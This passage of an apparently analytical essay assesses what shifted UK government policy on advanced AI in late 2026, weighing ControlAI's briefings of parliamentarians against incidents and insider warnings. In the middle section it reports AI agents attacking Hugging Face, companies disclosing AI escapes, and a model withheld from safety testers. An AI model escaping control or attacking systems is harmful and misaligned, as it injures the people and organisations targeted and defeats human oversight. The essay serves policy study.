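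ControlAI's UK statement has none of these binding features. Signatories call on ministers to keep a promise but do not promise to do anything themselves, so it is hard to say what would count as a breach. The September letter is clearer because it names a bill, and a signatory who later voted against that bill would appear inconsistent. But the Commons has not voted on the bill, and polls give little reason to think that an MP would lose a seat over superintelligence.

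The nearest precedent for a campaign to ban superintelligence by treaty is the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, formerly run by Beatrice Fihn, who signed the October 2025 statement. It asks legislators to sign a pledge to work for their country to join the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Many have signed the pledge, including in countries that host American nuclear weapons or rely on American protection, but by 2025 no nuclear-armed state or NATO member had joined the treaty. In Australia, Anthony Albanese persuaded the Labor Party in 2018 to promise to sign the treaty once in government. After he became prime minister in 2022, Australia stopped voting against the treaty at the United Nations and abstained instead, but by 2025 it had still not signed.

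Joining would have put Albanese in a dispute with the United States, Australia's main ally. A British prime minister who proposed a treaty against superintelligence while Trump was president would face the same difficulty. Legislators who sign a pledge about foreign policy can encourage their government to act, but the government has to conduct the negotiations and deal with the consequences when an ally objects.

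### What moved the government in late 2026

Between July and November 2026 the British government went from promising a bill on regulation for growth to warning that AI might escape human control. ControlAI briefed parliamentarians throughout the period, but so much else was happening that the timing alone can't show what changed ministers' minds.

Briefings and official warnings alone did not change the government's position. On 16 July, after about 20 months of briefings and nearly nine months after the October 2025 statement, a minister still gave peers the government's usual answer (Westminster Brief). In his February article, Hunt quoted a warning from AISI's December 2025 report that, in the worst case, people could suffer a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". Ministers therefore had this warning from their own experts almost a year before Burnham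 read AISI's letter aloud, but they took it more seriously the second time.

The incidents are the most obvious possible explanation. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and other companies then disclosed escapes of their own. According to IBTimes UK, Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The increase may partly reflect victims looking harder for signs of AI, but it would still have alarmed a prime minister. Burnham was also dealing with the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that week. Loss of control had been a scenario in a report, but people could now point to real cases involving companies and a government department.

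Warnings from inside the companies soon followed, and are hard to separate from the incidents because the attack on Hugging Face was one of Amodei's reasons for wanting a slowdown. The warnings reached the Commons. AJ Bell reports that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about a report that Anthropic had kept its latest model from AISI, and that Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security". Miotti says that Jacob Coxon's resignation caused lawmakers around the world "to wake up". His account is more credible because a campaign leader has reason to credit his own briefings instead, though the resignation also suited his argument that governments had to act at once.

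Burnham's account suggests that the government's advisers and the companies influenced him more than ControlAI did. In the statement 10 Downing Street published, he describes the danger as "Recursive Self Improvement", which is AISI's concern, and mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he told MPs this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". Politicians seldom credit lobbyists with changing their minds, so his silence about ControlAI proves little. But if the briefings had directly shaped his thinking, we might expect him to use some of their vocabulary.

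Most of the people who pressed him hardest that autumn were outside ControlAI's coalition. Onwurah, Davey, Liam Byrne and Darren Jones are all missing from the May list. The coalition did have members on both committees that called for an AI bill. Sobel chaired one, and Bloore was one of eleven members of the other, Byrne's committee, where he had helped question Narayan and two other ministers in July (Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026)). But Bloore's membership doesn't explain that committee's report, and the committee had plenty of alarming evidence from the companies themselves.

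Other groups were also campaigning in Parliament, which makes it even harder to credit ControlAI with everything that happened there. In August 2025 PauseAI got 60 parliamentarians to sign a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety promises. The signatories included Baroness Kidron and Lord Browne, both ControlAI supporters.

Burnham's arrival probably mattered too. He gave the AI minister a seat in cabinet, and he had less reason than Starmer to defend two years without a bill. But the change of prime minister did not settle the policy. In October, about three months after Burnham took office, Breese (2026) found in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. The new leader made a change of policy easier, but the pressure for one seems to have come from events.

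The incidents and the insiders' warnings therefore best explain the timing, while ControlAI's work better explains why advocates were prepared. It had written a bill by May, and Sobel had been looking for ways to legislate since at least March. When he cited the OpenAI attack in PoliticsHome, he was using a new example to support a view he already held. More than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter within three days of his speech, which would have been difficult without a list of people who already knew the argument. In the 1980s, the political scientist John Kingdon described this pattern, in which advocates develop a solution and wait, sometimes for years, until a crisis makes officials want one. Officials can still reject the solution on offer, as Burnham did when he took up the danger and the G20 but refused the ban.

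The influence of the October 2025 statement is the hardest to assess. Hunt cited it, Lake quoted its condition of scientific agreement, and Sobel signed it. It may have made the position respectable among people who already leaned towards it, but there is no sign that it directly persuaded a minister.

### Evidence that could settle the question

ControlAI already has some of the data needed to separate these explanations. If it published the date of each signature and whether a meeting came first, outsiders could see whether signatures came in steadily or surged after July and September. It could also name the MPs it briefed who didn't sign. Researchers could then check whether briefed MPs reacted to the incidents more strongly than others from the same party with similar interests. The comparison would still be imperfect, because an MP who accepts a meeting about extinction is probably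 already curious about it.

A better test would randomise the order in which ControlAI approaches legislators. Daniel Bergan ran a similar experiment in New Hampshire, where constituents emailed a random selection of state representatives before votes on a smoking ban, and he found that the emails increased support for the ban. ControlAI could try this in a country where it has only just begun, and it would lose little because it can't brief everyone in the same month.

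Comparing countries would also help show whether the briefings made a difference. By May 2026 one ControlAI employee had met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, while its small American team had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices, according to lgonza. Legislators in all these countries heard about the same incidents. If legislators in places where ControlAI has never worked, such as Japan or Australia, became just as worried in the autumn, the briefings probably added little to the general alarm. If demands for a ban appeared mainly where ControlAI had held meetings, that would support its account, as long as it hadn't chosen the most receptive countries.

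The most direct evidence about ministers will come from official records. Disclosures of ministerial meetings for the second half of 2026 will show whether ControlAI gained access that it lacked before, and government papers may eventually show which warnings reached Burnham and when. If the incidents alone drove the shift, interest should fade when they stop. Parliamentarians who keep asking for a law after that will have shown more commitment than they did by signing.
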